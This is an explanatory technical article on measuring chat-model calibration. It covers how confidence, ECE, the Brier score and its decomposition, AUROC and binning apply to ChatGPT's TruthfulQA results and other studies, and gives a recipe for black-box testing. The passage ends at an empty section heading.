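# Black-box calibration of chat models: does expressed confidence track accuracy, and why are models overconfident?

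## What calibration means and what can be seen from outside a chat model

Calibration is the match between how sure a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea applies to chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they will usually give a numerical confidence with an answer if asked. For example, a model asked for 952 − 55 might answer 897 with 61% confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used this example in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, their paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

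The answer is correct, but that does not show that 61% was the right confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about 61 in 100 of the answers it gives at 61% confidence will be right, so a correct answer and a wrong one, such as 907, are both consistent with good calibration. A single answer can disprove a stated confidence only if the model gave 100% and was wrong. For any other number, the tester has to ask many questions with known answers, group the answers given with about the same confidence, and count how many in each group are right.

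*Confidence* is the probability, according to some signal from the model, that an answer is correct, and *accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. A model is *calibrated* on a set of questions if accuracy matches confidence at every confidence level, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right, and about 30% of those with 30% confidence. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy. *Discrimination* is a separate property that measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

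Calibration depends on the set of questions used to measure it. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the addition and subtraction tasks that Lin and colleagues used, and 65% on a second set of questions with many correct answers each ("Name any prime number below 208"). A model with these accuracies that had learned to state about 20% confidence every time would look well calibrated on the first set and badly underconfident on the second.

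Calibration, accuracy and discrimination are different properties, as three hypothetical models show. Model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives 100% confidence every time, so it is accurate but overconfident by 20 points. Model B gets 30 right and gives 30% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but mostly wrong. Neither has any discrimination, because a confidence level that never changes can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, however it is relabelled. Model C gets 50 right, with 95% confidence on each of those and 90% on each of the 50 it gets wrong. Its mean confidence is 92.5%, so it is overconfident by 42.5 points, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A user who noticed this could read "90%" as "wrong".

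Real models show a milder version of the same split. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a confidence with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A model that guessed among the four options and gave 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, though several of those five had reasonable accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had almost the same Brier score (0.105 against 0.103). *ConfidenceBench* also stresses that its most accurate model was not its best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview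 and Claude Opus 4.6, both have a reported score of 0.103, and the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination.

### Token probabilities and levels of access

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. The probability of token i is

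P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 these are the model's token probabilities as they stand. A lower temperature concentrates the draw on the likeliest tokens and a higher one spreads it out. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

Developers first train a *base model* only to predict the next token of existing text. They then turn it into a *chat model* through *post-training*, which includes instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good replies) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs). Base models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities, but post-training often makes their calibration worse.

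A token probability, even a well-calibrated one, measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the answer itself. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both name the same man, but a model may split its probability between them and many other phrasings, so each has a low probability even though the total is high. Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases is sometimes feasible for a short answer, but Lin and colleagues point out that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

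How much of this an outsider can see depends on the access the provider gives:

- **Text only.** The tester sends a prompt and reads the reply, as any user does. This is black-box access in the strict sense.
- **Text with token probabilities.** The provider also returns the probability of each token in the reply, often with those of a few runners-up.
- **Internal states.** Whoever holds the model's weights can also read the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and can train a separate predictor of correctness on them.

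Researchers use the terms "black-box" and "white-box" differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues classify methods based on token probabilities as white-box, while Chauvin and colleagues call their own method black-box, although it reads only token probabilities. So a "black-box" result may depend on data that users of the chat product never get.

A tester who sees only a model's text needs a substitute for the hidden probability, called a *proxy confidence*. The simplest is a number that the model gives when asked, which most papers call verbalised confidence. The tester can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The third kind of proxy measures agreement among repeated answers. For example, Kadavath and colleagues list five brainstormed answers to the question of who was the third president of the United States. Two of the five are Thomas Jefferson, so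 the answer agreement for Jefferson is 40%.

### From base models to closed chat models

The 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic is the usual starting point for research on whether language models can predict their own correctness. They studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single token and so has no paraphrases. Calibration generally improved with model size, but it also depended on the question format. Both accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

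The researchers then turned to open questions. The model produced an answer, and a second prompt showed it the question and that answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had much less effect on how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped, at least when answers were short. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. The models had more trouble judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because the mistakes a model generates are the ones it also rates as plausible.

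In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For the training data, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question and recorded how many were right. After training on trivia, P(IK) was good at separating new trivia questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong (0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it scored only 0.606 on Lambada, a test of completing stories. P(IK) may not measure self-knowledge, since a model could do well by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is evidence for some self-knowledge.

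P(True) and P(IK) both require more than the model's text. P(True) is a token probability, and P(IK) comes from an extra output that the researchers attached to the network. They had also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but stopped after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

Lin and colleagues had just taken that route with GPT-3. They trained it to state its confidence using about 10,000 arithmetic questions with its own answers, each labeled with its actual accuracy on that type of question. These labels were crude because they ignored differences in difficulty within a type. GPT-3 did poorly on two-digit multiplication, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence. The researchers trained the model only on addition and subtraction, then tested its confidence on two other kinds of question. They compared the results with a constant baseline,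 the single confidence that scored best on the training set.

| Test set | Squared error, stated confidence | Squared error, constant baseline | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with many right answers | 22.0 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 31.1 |
| Multiplication and division | 15.5 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 8.5 |

(All figures are percentages, and lower is better.) The paper concludes that stated confidence generalises well to both sets. The first row supports that, but on multiplication and division the constant did as well on squared error and much better on calibration error. The paper attributes this to these questions being about as hard as the training ones, which favours a constant. The experiment did show that a model can put a fairly well-calibrated confidence into words after being trained to do so.

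Users of commercial chat models cannot usually count on such training, or on seeing the probabilities. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, describe GPT, Claude and Gemini as models that outsiders can reach only by sending inputs and reading outputs through the provider's programming interface (API), and this rules out most methods that work on a model's parameters. Token probabilities have since become harder to get from the leading companies:

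- **Anthropic.** In the compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software, the field for token probabilities is "always empty", according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*.
- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025. When a developer later asked on Google's forum why the newest models did not return them (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models.
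- **OpenAI.** GPT-5.4 returns them only with its reasoning switched off, and with any other setting the request produces an error, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* explains. The reasoning settings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* run from "low" to "max" and do not include "none", so if the company has kept the rule, that model returns no token probabilities at all.

One likely reason providers withhold token probabilities is fear of distillation, the training of a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. The copy learns more from each output if it comes with probabilities, as O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* notes. Open-weight models are the main exception. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues queried the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each step. A method that has to work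 on every model, including the strongest closed ones, can use only text.

### What the confidence is for

A confidence figure is useful if someone acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs. The usual actions are to abstain from answering, or to pass the question to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. *Log probabilities*, a guide from the model-hosting company Together AI, recommends using token probabilities to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model.

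Some of these uses need only discrimination. A team that can check 20 answers a day should check the 20 with the lowest confidence, whether the numbers run from 10% to 90% or from 91% to 99%. Calibration matters when the decision depends on the number itself. Say a check costs 1 unit and an undetected error costs 10. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%, which means confidence below 90% if the model is calibrated. Xie and colleagues imagine a model that gives 95% confidence to a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease when its knowledge would warrant about 40%. Under the 90% rule, nobody would check that diagnosis, even though at 40% confidence the expected cost of letting it through is 6 units, compared with 1 for the check.

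When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, the same decisions come up repeatedly. At each step the system could continue, ask the user, change its plan or stop, and an early mistake can cause later steps to fail. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

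## How calibration is scored

*Does ChatGPT Know that It Does Not Know?* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a histogram detailed enough to recompute all the common calibration scores. The researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. The histogram shows 806 of the answers at seven confidence levels.

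| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 29% | 41 |
| 75% | 2 | 11 | 13 | 15% | 60 |
| 80% | 20 | 44 | 64 | 31% | 49 |
| 85% | 17 | 39 | 56 | 30% | 55 |
| 90% | 64 | 92 | 156 | 41% | 49 |
| 95% | 164 | 133 | 297 | 55% | 40 |
| 100% | 138 | 68 | 206 | 67% | 33 |

Mean confidence is 92.7% and accuracy is 50.7%. The paper's figures are 92.49% and 50.49%, and the difference is presumably due to the 11 answers missing from the histogram.

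In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, c_i is the confidence in answer i as a fraction, and y_i is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When answers are grouped, group k has n_k answers, mean confidence c_k and accuracy a_k. Overall accuracy is a.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

The simplest score is the average signed gap:

Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)

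For ChatGPT, this signed average is 41.9 points. A negative value would mean underconfidence. Opposite errors cancel in a signed average, so a model that is 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half scores zero despite being miscalibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by taking the size of the gap in each group, whatever its direction, and averaging over the groups in proportion to their size:

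ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N) |a_k − c_k|

With the seven confidence levels as groups, the 206 answers at 100% contribute 206/806 × 0.33 = 0.084 to the ECE. The 13 answers at 75% contribute only 0.010, although their gap is nearly twice as wide. The ECE for all seven levels is 0.42. This equals the overconfidence because ChatGPT was too confident at every level, so no underconfidence offset it. In general, ECE is at least as large as the overconfidence but doesn't show the direction of the error, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both.

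A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence, like Model B in the previous section, gets a perfect ECE despite having no discrimination, as *CALIBER* (2026) warns. Training can produce something similar. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration as well as for correct answers. ECE fell, but the model got no better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. It had mostly moved answers between a few confidence values it used often. If a model's confidence stays high, ECE can also fall just because its accuracy rises towards that confidence.

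*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats a related criticism, that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if any other statement gets a worse one. Suppose a model correctly estimates that half its answers each have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%. Reporting those estimates gives an ECE of zero, apart from sampling noise, but so does reporting 60% for every answer. ECE therefore doesn't penalize the model for leaving out the difference between the two groups.

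### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score compares each confidence with its own outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence costs 1, a right one costs 0, and any answer given with 50% confidence costs 0.25. To see why the rule is strictly proper, take an answer whose true chance of being right is p. If the model states c, the expected cost is

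p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence c. The second is zero only when c = p, so stating p minimizes the expected penalty. This result depends on squaring the error. With p = 0.6, the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. If the penalty were the plain distance |c − y|, it would average 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the scoring would encourage overconfidence.

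ChatGPT's Brier score on the histogram is 0.41. A constant 50.7% would have scored 0.25, so by this measure the stated confidences were much worse than no information at all. That is too harsh on them, since accuracy does climb from about 30% at the lower levels to 67% at the top. Splitting the score shows what went wrong:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ_k (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)². This is the calibration error, squared, so despite its name a low value is good. Here it is 0.181.
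- Resolution = Σ_k (n_k/N)(a_k − a)². It measures how far accuracy at each level departs from overall accuracy, and a high value is good. Here it is 0.018.
- Uncertainty = a(1 − a). It depends only on how many answers were right, and here it is 0.250.

The sum is 0.181 − 0.018 + 0.250 = 0.413. The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence, as they do here, and approximate when a group contains a range of confidences.

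If each stated confidence is replaced with the accuracy of the answers that received it, "100%" becomes 67%, "95%" becomes 55%, and so on down the table. Calibration error then falls to zero by construction, because the new labels are calculated from the same answers used to test them. But the Brier score falls only to 0.23, a small improvement on the 0.25 for a constant confidence.

| | As stated | Relabelled with observed accuracy | Constant 50.7% |
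|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 41.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Relabelling can therefore remove most of ChatGPT's excess Brier score. The rest comes from low resolution, which relabelling can't increase because two answers that both came with "95%" get the same new label.

The same split can reverse a ranking based on ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with answer agreement on 842 questions put to small open-weight models, after recalibrating both signals. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it mostly stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28% and had only half the resolution of answer agreement (0.032 against 0.064). Answer agreement had the better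 Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

The Brier score includes an uncertainty term, a(1 − a), which depends only on the model's accuracy, a. A model that is right 95% of the time can score about 0.05 by giving every answer 95% confidence, while one that is right half the time can get below 0.25 only if its confidence tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty are therefore not comparable unless a(1 − a), the score for constant confidence equal to accuracy, is reported with them.

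### AUROC, correlation and monotonicity

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler way to read it. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that this half credit gives an uninformative signal a score of 0.5. The histogram has 409 right and 397 wrong answers, which make 162,373 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 53% of them, the wrong answer does in 23%, and 24% are ties, so AUROC is 0.65. Subtracting 40 points from every confidence would not change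 AUROC, because it depends only on how the confidences are ordered.

With this many ties, the half credit matters a lot. The result would be 0.53 if ties counted as losses and 0.77 if they counted as wins.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy is easier to misread. Pearson's formula is

r = Σ (x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (z − z̄)²)

where x is confidence, and z can be either the accuracy of a whole level or the outcome of a single answer. Yuan and colleagues report 95.16% for TruthfulQA. Correlating the seven confidence levels with their seven accuracies, each level weighted by its number of answers, gives 0.95, so this is evidently the calculation they did. Across the 806 single answers, r is only 0.26.

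Both correlations are correct. The 0.95 means that average accuracy rises almost linearly with stated confidence, while the 0.26 means that a single stated confidence is a fairly weak guide to whether that answer is right. The first is much higher because right and wrong answers are mixed at every level, and averaging within levels removes nearly all of that variation. The levels account for only 7% of the variation between right and wrong answers, as measured by the ratio of resolution to uncertainty. Neither correlation detects overconfidence. For example, r across levels would still be 0.95 if ChatGPT had stated 40 points less confidence on every answer.

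Yuan and colleagues also defined a monotonicity score, which checks whether accuracy goes up at each step from one level to the next:

MS = (1/Z) Σ_k ½(n_k + n_{k+1}) · sign(a_{k+1} − a_k)

Z is the sum of the weights ½(n_k + n_{k+1}). The score is 1 if accuracy rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. In the histogram, accuracy falls twice, between the 70% and 75% confidence levels (weight 13.5) and between the 80% and 85% levels (weight 60). All the weights add up to 696, so the score is (696 − 2 × 73.5)/696 = 0.79, close to the published 78.91%.

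The monotonicity score is fragile because it ignores the size of each change in accuracy between confidence levels. Accuracy was 31.3% at the 80% level and 30.4% at the 85% level. One more right answer among the 56 at 85% would have turned that fall into a rise and raised the score from 0.79 to 0.96.

### Bins, round numbers and small samples

To compute ECE, continuous confidences must first be sorted into bins, usually ten of equal width. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two errors that binning introduces, sampling noise in each bin's averages and cancellation within a bin. For example, suppose the bin from 80% to 90% holds 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 92% are right, and 50 at 88% confidence, of which 78% are right. Each half is miscalibrated by 10 points, but the bin's measured error is zero because its average confidence and accuracy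 are both 85%.

Merging bins can therefore lower ECE but never raise it. The TruthfulQA histogram gives 0.42 with any set of bins because all its gaps are in the same direction. The choice of bins matters more for a better-calibrated model. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the same replies, ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with ten "equal-mass" bins, which each hold the same number of answers. A model with an ECE of 0.07 would be rated better or worse than GPT-5.2 depending on the method.

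Chat models make this worse by using few distinct numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests of six models, each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. (In the TruthfulQA histogram, the top three make up 82%.) Most bins are then nearly empty, and changing which bin a boundary value goes into can move a large share of the data. Michael and colleagues put 90% in the same bin as 95% and gave exactly 100% its own bin. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses bins that include their upper edge, so 90% goes with 85%, and 95% with 100%. On the TruthfulQA data, that choice alone would determine the bin for 156 answers. Equal-mass bins don't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of its replies, so ten equal-mass bins would have to put identical confidences in different bins. For stated confidence, it is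 usually simplest to treat each number the model used as its own group, as in the table above, and to merge only the rare ones.

When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, users also have few thresholds to choose from. Accepting only the TruthfulQA answers given at 100% confidence would keep 26% of them, with 67% accuracy. The next available threshold, 95%, would keep 62% of the answers, with 60% accuracy. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found only eight distinct values when Qwen3-32B classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% would have required rejecting 39.7%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports an extreme case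 in which GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on yes-no reading questions offered only one acceptance level.

Gaps between thresholds can distort scores too. A common summary plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected and takes the area under the curve. Some researchers join the points with straight lines, which assumes that users can choose thresholds between them, such as one between 95% and 100%. Others draw steps. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods for Qwen3-32B and found that agreement among four repeated answers ranked first with straight lines and last with steps. They recommend steps because users can't choose those intermediate thresholds.

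Small samples add a different kind of error. Only 13 TruthfulQA answers had 75% confidence, and two of them were right. The 95% interval for accuracy at that confidence level is about 4% to 42%, too wide to show that accuracy is really lower there than at the 70% level. At 100% confidence, with 206 answers, the interval is about 60% to 73%.

This noise does not average out in ECE, because any chance departure from perfect calibration counts as a positive error. Small tests therefore make models look worse calibrated than they are. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists among ECE's faults that the same model's score falls as the number of test questions rises. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calculates that, for the squared version of the score, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to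 1 has an expected value of roughly K/(6n), with K bins and n questions. With 10 bins and 100 questions this is 0.017, which corresponds to a typical gap of 13 points per bin. With 1,000 questions the typical gap is still 4 points. Adding bins reduces cancellation but increases this noise, so no number of bins is right for every test.

Testers usually show the noise with a bootstrap. They draw the same number of questions at random from the test, with replacement, and recompute the score, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Ghosh and colleagues predicted in advance that three confidence signals would differ in ECE. Over their full test data, the best and worst differed by 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Because the interval includes zero, they reported that the prediction had failed.

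### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no answer or no usable confidence. A model may decline to quote a copyrighted book, write "I'm not sure", or return broken formatting. Dropping these replies is easiest, but it makes a model that refuses hard questions look better than one that attempts them.

Suppose a model is asked 100 four-option questions. It answers 80 with 90% confidence, gets 72 of them right, and refuses the other 20. On the 80 it answers, it is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal or unreadable reply as a random choice with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Under that rule, the model scores about 0.11 across all 100 questions. They chose the rule because excluding such replies would favour the models that refuse most often on difficult questions. It is unclear whether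 all their published scores follow it, because the main results table counts only non-refused replies (488 of 600 for GPT-5 Nano).

The 25% rule also generously treats every refusal as a perfectly calibrated guess, so a model whose Brier score is above 0.1875 would improve its score by refusing every question. The rule has no obvious equivalent for open questions, where the chance of guessing right is close to zero.

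Michael and colleagues instead dropped replies they could not parse, replies that gave every option zero confidence, and 54 in which the model hedged with words such as "maybe". To compare the models fairly on the same questions, they then kept only those for which every model had given a usable reply, which cut their set of law-school logic problems from 230 to 86. Under this rule, one model's bad formatting can remove a question for all of them, and if failures are more common on hard questions, the remaining set is easier than the original.

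*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* mixes the two approaches by computing accuracy over all replies but confidence scores only over those with a valid confidence. Each choice is defensible by itself, but a reader who subtracts the reported accuracy from the mean confidence compares two different sets of answers.

### Errors in grading free text

Multiple-choice answers can be graded by comparing letters, but grading free-text answers takes judgement, such as deciding whether "the first US president" matches the reference answer "George Washington". Most researchers leave that to a program. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic grading (string matching, similarity measures or another language model), and only 14 of those checked the grader against human judgements.

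Grading errors shift measured calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy is 0.90 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 56%, so the model appears 4 points more overconfident than it is. If the tester estimates the grader's two error rates from a human-graded sample, they can correct the measured accuracy to (0.56 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.60. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of correction and adds confidence intervals that allow for the limited size of both the test and the human-graded sample.

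Such one-sided errors occur. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand and found that 195 were right. In the other five cases, the grader had rejected a correct maths answer because of its formatting.

AUROC depends on which answers the grader gets wrong, so correcting average accuracy does not repair it. Ilia and Aziz graded the answers of four small open-weight models by hand and compared seven confidence signals under human and automatic grading. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, stated confidence was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.92. Even automatic graders that agreed well with people lowered this by 0.11 on average, and mediocre ones lowered it by 0.22. Good signals generally lost the most because their AUROC was higher to begin with, and weak ones sometimes gained. For a Qwen model on the same questions, poor graders ranked the signal that was best under human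 grading 6.3 out of seven on average, and the worst signal 1.3.

Graders that agree with people about equally often could still produce quite different rankings, because the rankings also depend on whether a grader's mistakes fall on high-confidence or low-confidence answers. A single agreement figure does not show where the mistakes fall.

### A recipe for a black-box test

1. Choose several hundred questions at least, both easy and hard, and use closed answers if the subject allows it. Fix the grading method, the bins and the rule for refusals before collecting any replies.
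2. Explain the confidence scale in the prompt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues told models that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options, and asked for a whole number in a fixed format.
3. Keep every reply. Report the share of refusals and unreadable replies for each model, and compute the scores both with and without them.
4. If a program does the grading, check a sample by hand that includes high-confidence and low-confidence answers. About 100 answers per model and question set were enough for Ilia and Aziz to separate good graders from bad ones. Then compare AUROC under the two sets of grades.
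5. Publish the number of right and wrong answers at each stated confidence. Anyone can then recompute the scores with other bins.
6. Report accuracy, signed overconfidence, AUROC and the Brier score with its three parts, next to the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to average accuracy. If ECE is included, name the bins.
7. Bootstrap over questions. Three runs of 200 questions produce 600 replies but still only 200 questions, so all the replies to one question should stay together in the resampling. To compare two models, use the same resampled questions for both.
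8. If the confidences need relabelling, work out the new labels on one half of the questions and test them on the other half.

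## Three proxy signals tested on ChatGPT

Yuan and colleagues, whose TruthfulQA results supplied the histogram in the previous section, tested whether ChatGPT could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, using only its text output. Their 2024 paper covers an early ChatGPT, so its numbers don't describe current models. It is still useful because they tested stated confidence, self-judgement and answer agreement on the same model, and the three gave very different estimates of its confidence.

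### Datasets and prompts

The researchers used five datasets. TruthfulQA and MMLU are the multiple-choice tests described earlier. In analytic entailment, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in language identification, it identifies the language of a text. In modified arithmetic, the model sees five worked sums with an arrow in place of the equals sign and has to complete a sixth. The correct answer is the ordinary sum in some problems and the sum plus one in others.

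The samples for each MMLU subject seem to have been much smaller than the 817 TruthfulQA questions. The published accuracies are consistent with at most 100 questions per subject. For example, 58.16% in high-school chemistry matches 57 correct answers out of 98. The paper's breakdown of modified arithmetic covers 269 answers.

All prompts were zero-shot, meaning that they contained no solved example questions, apart from the sums that are part of each arithmetic problem. The temperature was 0.7, so repeated answers could differ. In their slides, Yuan and colleagues illustrate the signals with the question "1+1=?":

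- **Stated percentage.** The user writes "Answer the question and give your confidence (%)", followed by the question.
- **True-or-false check.** ChatGPT answers first, and the user then asks "Is the answer true or false?"
- **Repeated asking.** The user puts the same question several times, and the tester checks whether the answers agree.
- **Thinking again.** ChatGPT answers, the user writes "Please think again", and the tester checks whether the answer changes.

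The paper treats the last two as versions of one proxy, answer agreement, but they behaved quite differently.

### Stated percentages

ChatGPT's average stated confidence was 93.64%, and its accuracy was 49.99%. The ECE was 43.11 in hundredths, or 0.43 on the scale used above. By this measure ChatGPT was severely overconfident, but on four of the five datasets its accuracy did tend to rise with its stated confidence:

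| Dataset | Correlation between confidence and accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 95.16 |
| Analytic entailment | 87.95 |
| Language identification | 74.97 |
| MMLU | 54.47 |
| Modified arithmetic | −33.45 |

Single answers are hard to judge even when the correlation across confidence levels is 95%. The figure for modified arithmetic was negative because ChatGPT kept adding normally, with very high confidence, when the arrow meant something else.

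The correlation varied widely across MMLU's 57 subjects. It was above 0.50 in 35 of them and negative in some. I would not read much into any single subject, though, because each has about 100 questions spread over several confidence levels.

A much newer ChatGPT also overstated its chances of success but showed some ability to rank problems by how likely it was to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometric analysis, stated its chance of resolving each one, and then tried. Its mean forecast on the 87 problems that survived an audit was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was 0.71, and the model resolved 23.5% of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 7.1% of the rest. These ranking results rest on only nine successes. The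 design also guaranteed high forecasts, because the model could list only problems it gave at least a 50% chance. Even if every forecast had been 50%, the mean would have been about 40 points above the success rate.

### The true-or-false check

When asked whether its answers were true or false, ChatGPT called 95.36% of them true. It did so slightly more often for wrong answers than for right ones, so the check was useless for filtering out errors. About half of the answers it called true were right, roughly the same share as among all its answers.

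The question resembles P(True), the token probability that the 2022 Anthropic study used, but a tester who sees only text gets one word instead of a probability, which loses some information. Suppose the model's probability of replying "true" is 90% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones. At temperature 0.7, it would write "true" for about 96% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones, and a tester could see the difference by counting replies. If the probabilities were 99.9% and 99%, the replies would look almost identical, but a tester with access to the probabilities could still use them to rank the answers.

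This may be why P(True) can work where the written verdict fails. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that P(True) ranked right answers well above wrong ones for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on trivia questions. The model and questions were different, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT's hidden probabilities were any good.

More capable models have made the same mistake. *The Riddle of Reflection*, a study of Indian riddles in several languages, had models judge their own answers with "Yes" or "No".

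In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 39.09%. It confirmed all of its right answers, but also more than 95% of its wrong ones. A "No" was therefore always correct, but the model gave one for fewer than 3 in 100 answers. A "Yes" raised the chance that an answer was right only from 39% to 40%.

*UQ* (2025), which uses language models to check proposed answers to unsolved questions, reports that all the frontier models it tested were similarly optimistic about their own answers and those of models from the same developer. Moving from OpenAI's o3-mini to the stronger o3 reduced this bias, and a pipeline that put o3 through several rounds of checking largely removed it. A single quick verdict may therefore not show what a model can detect with more effort.

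### Repeated asking and "please think again"

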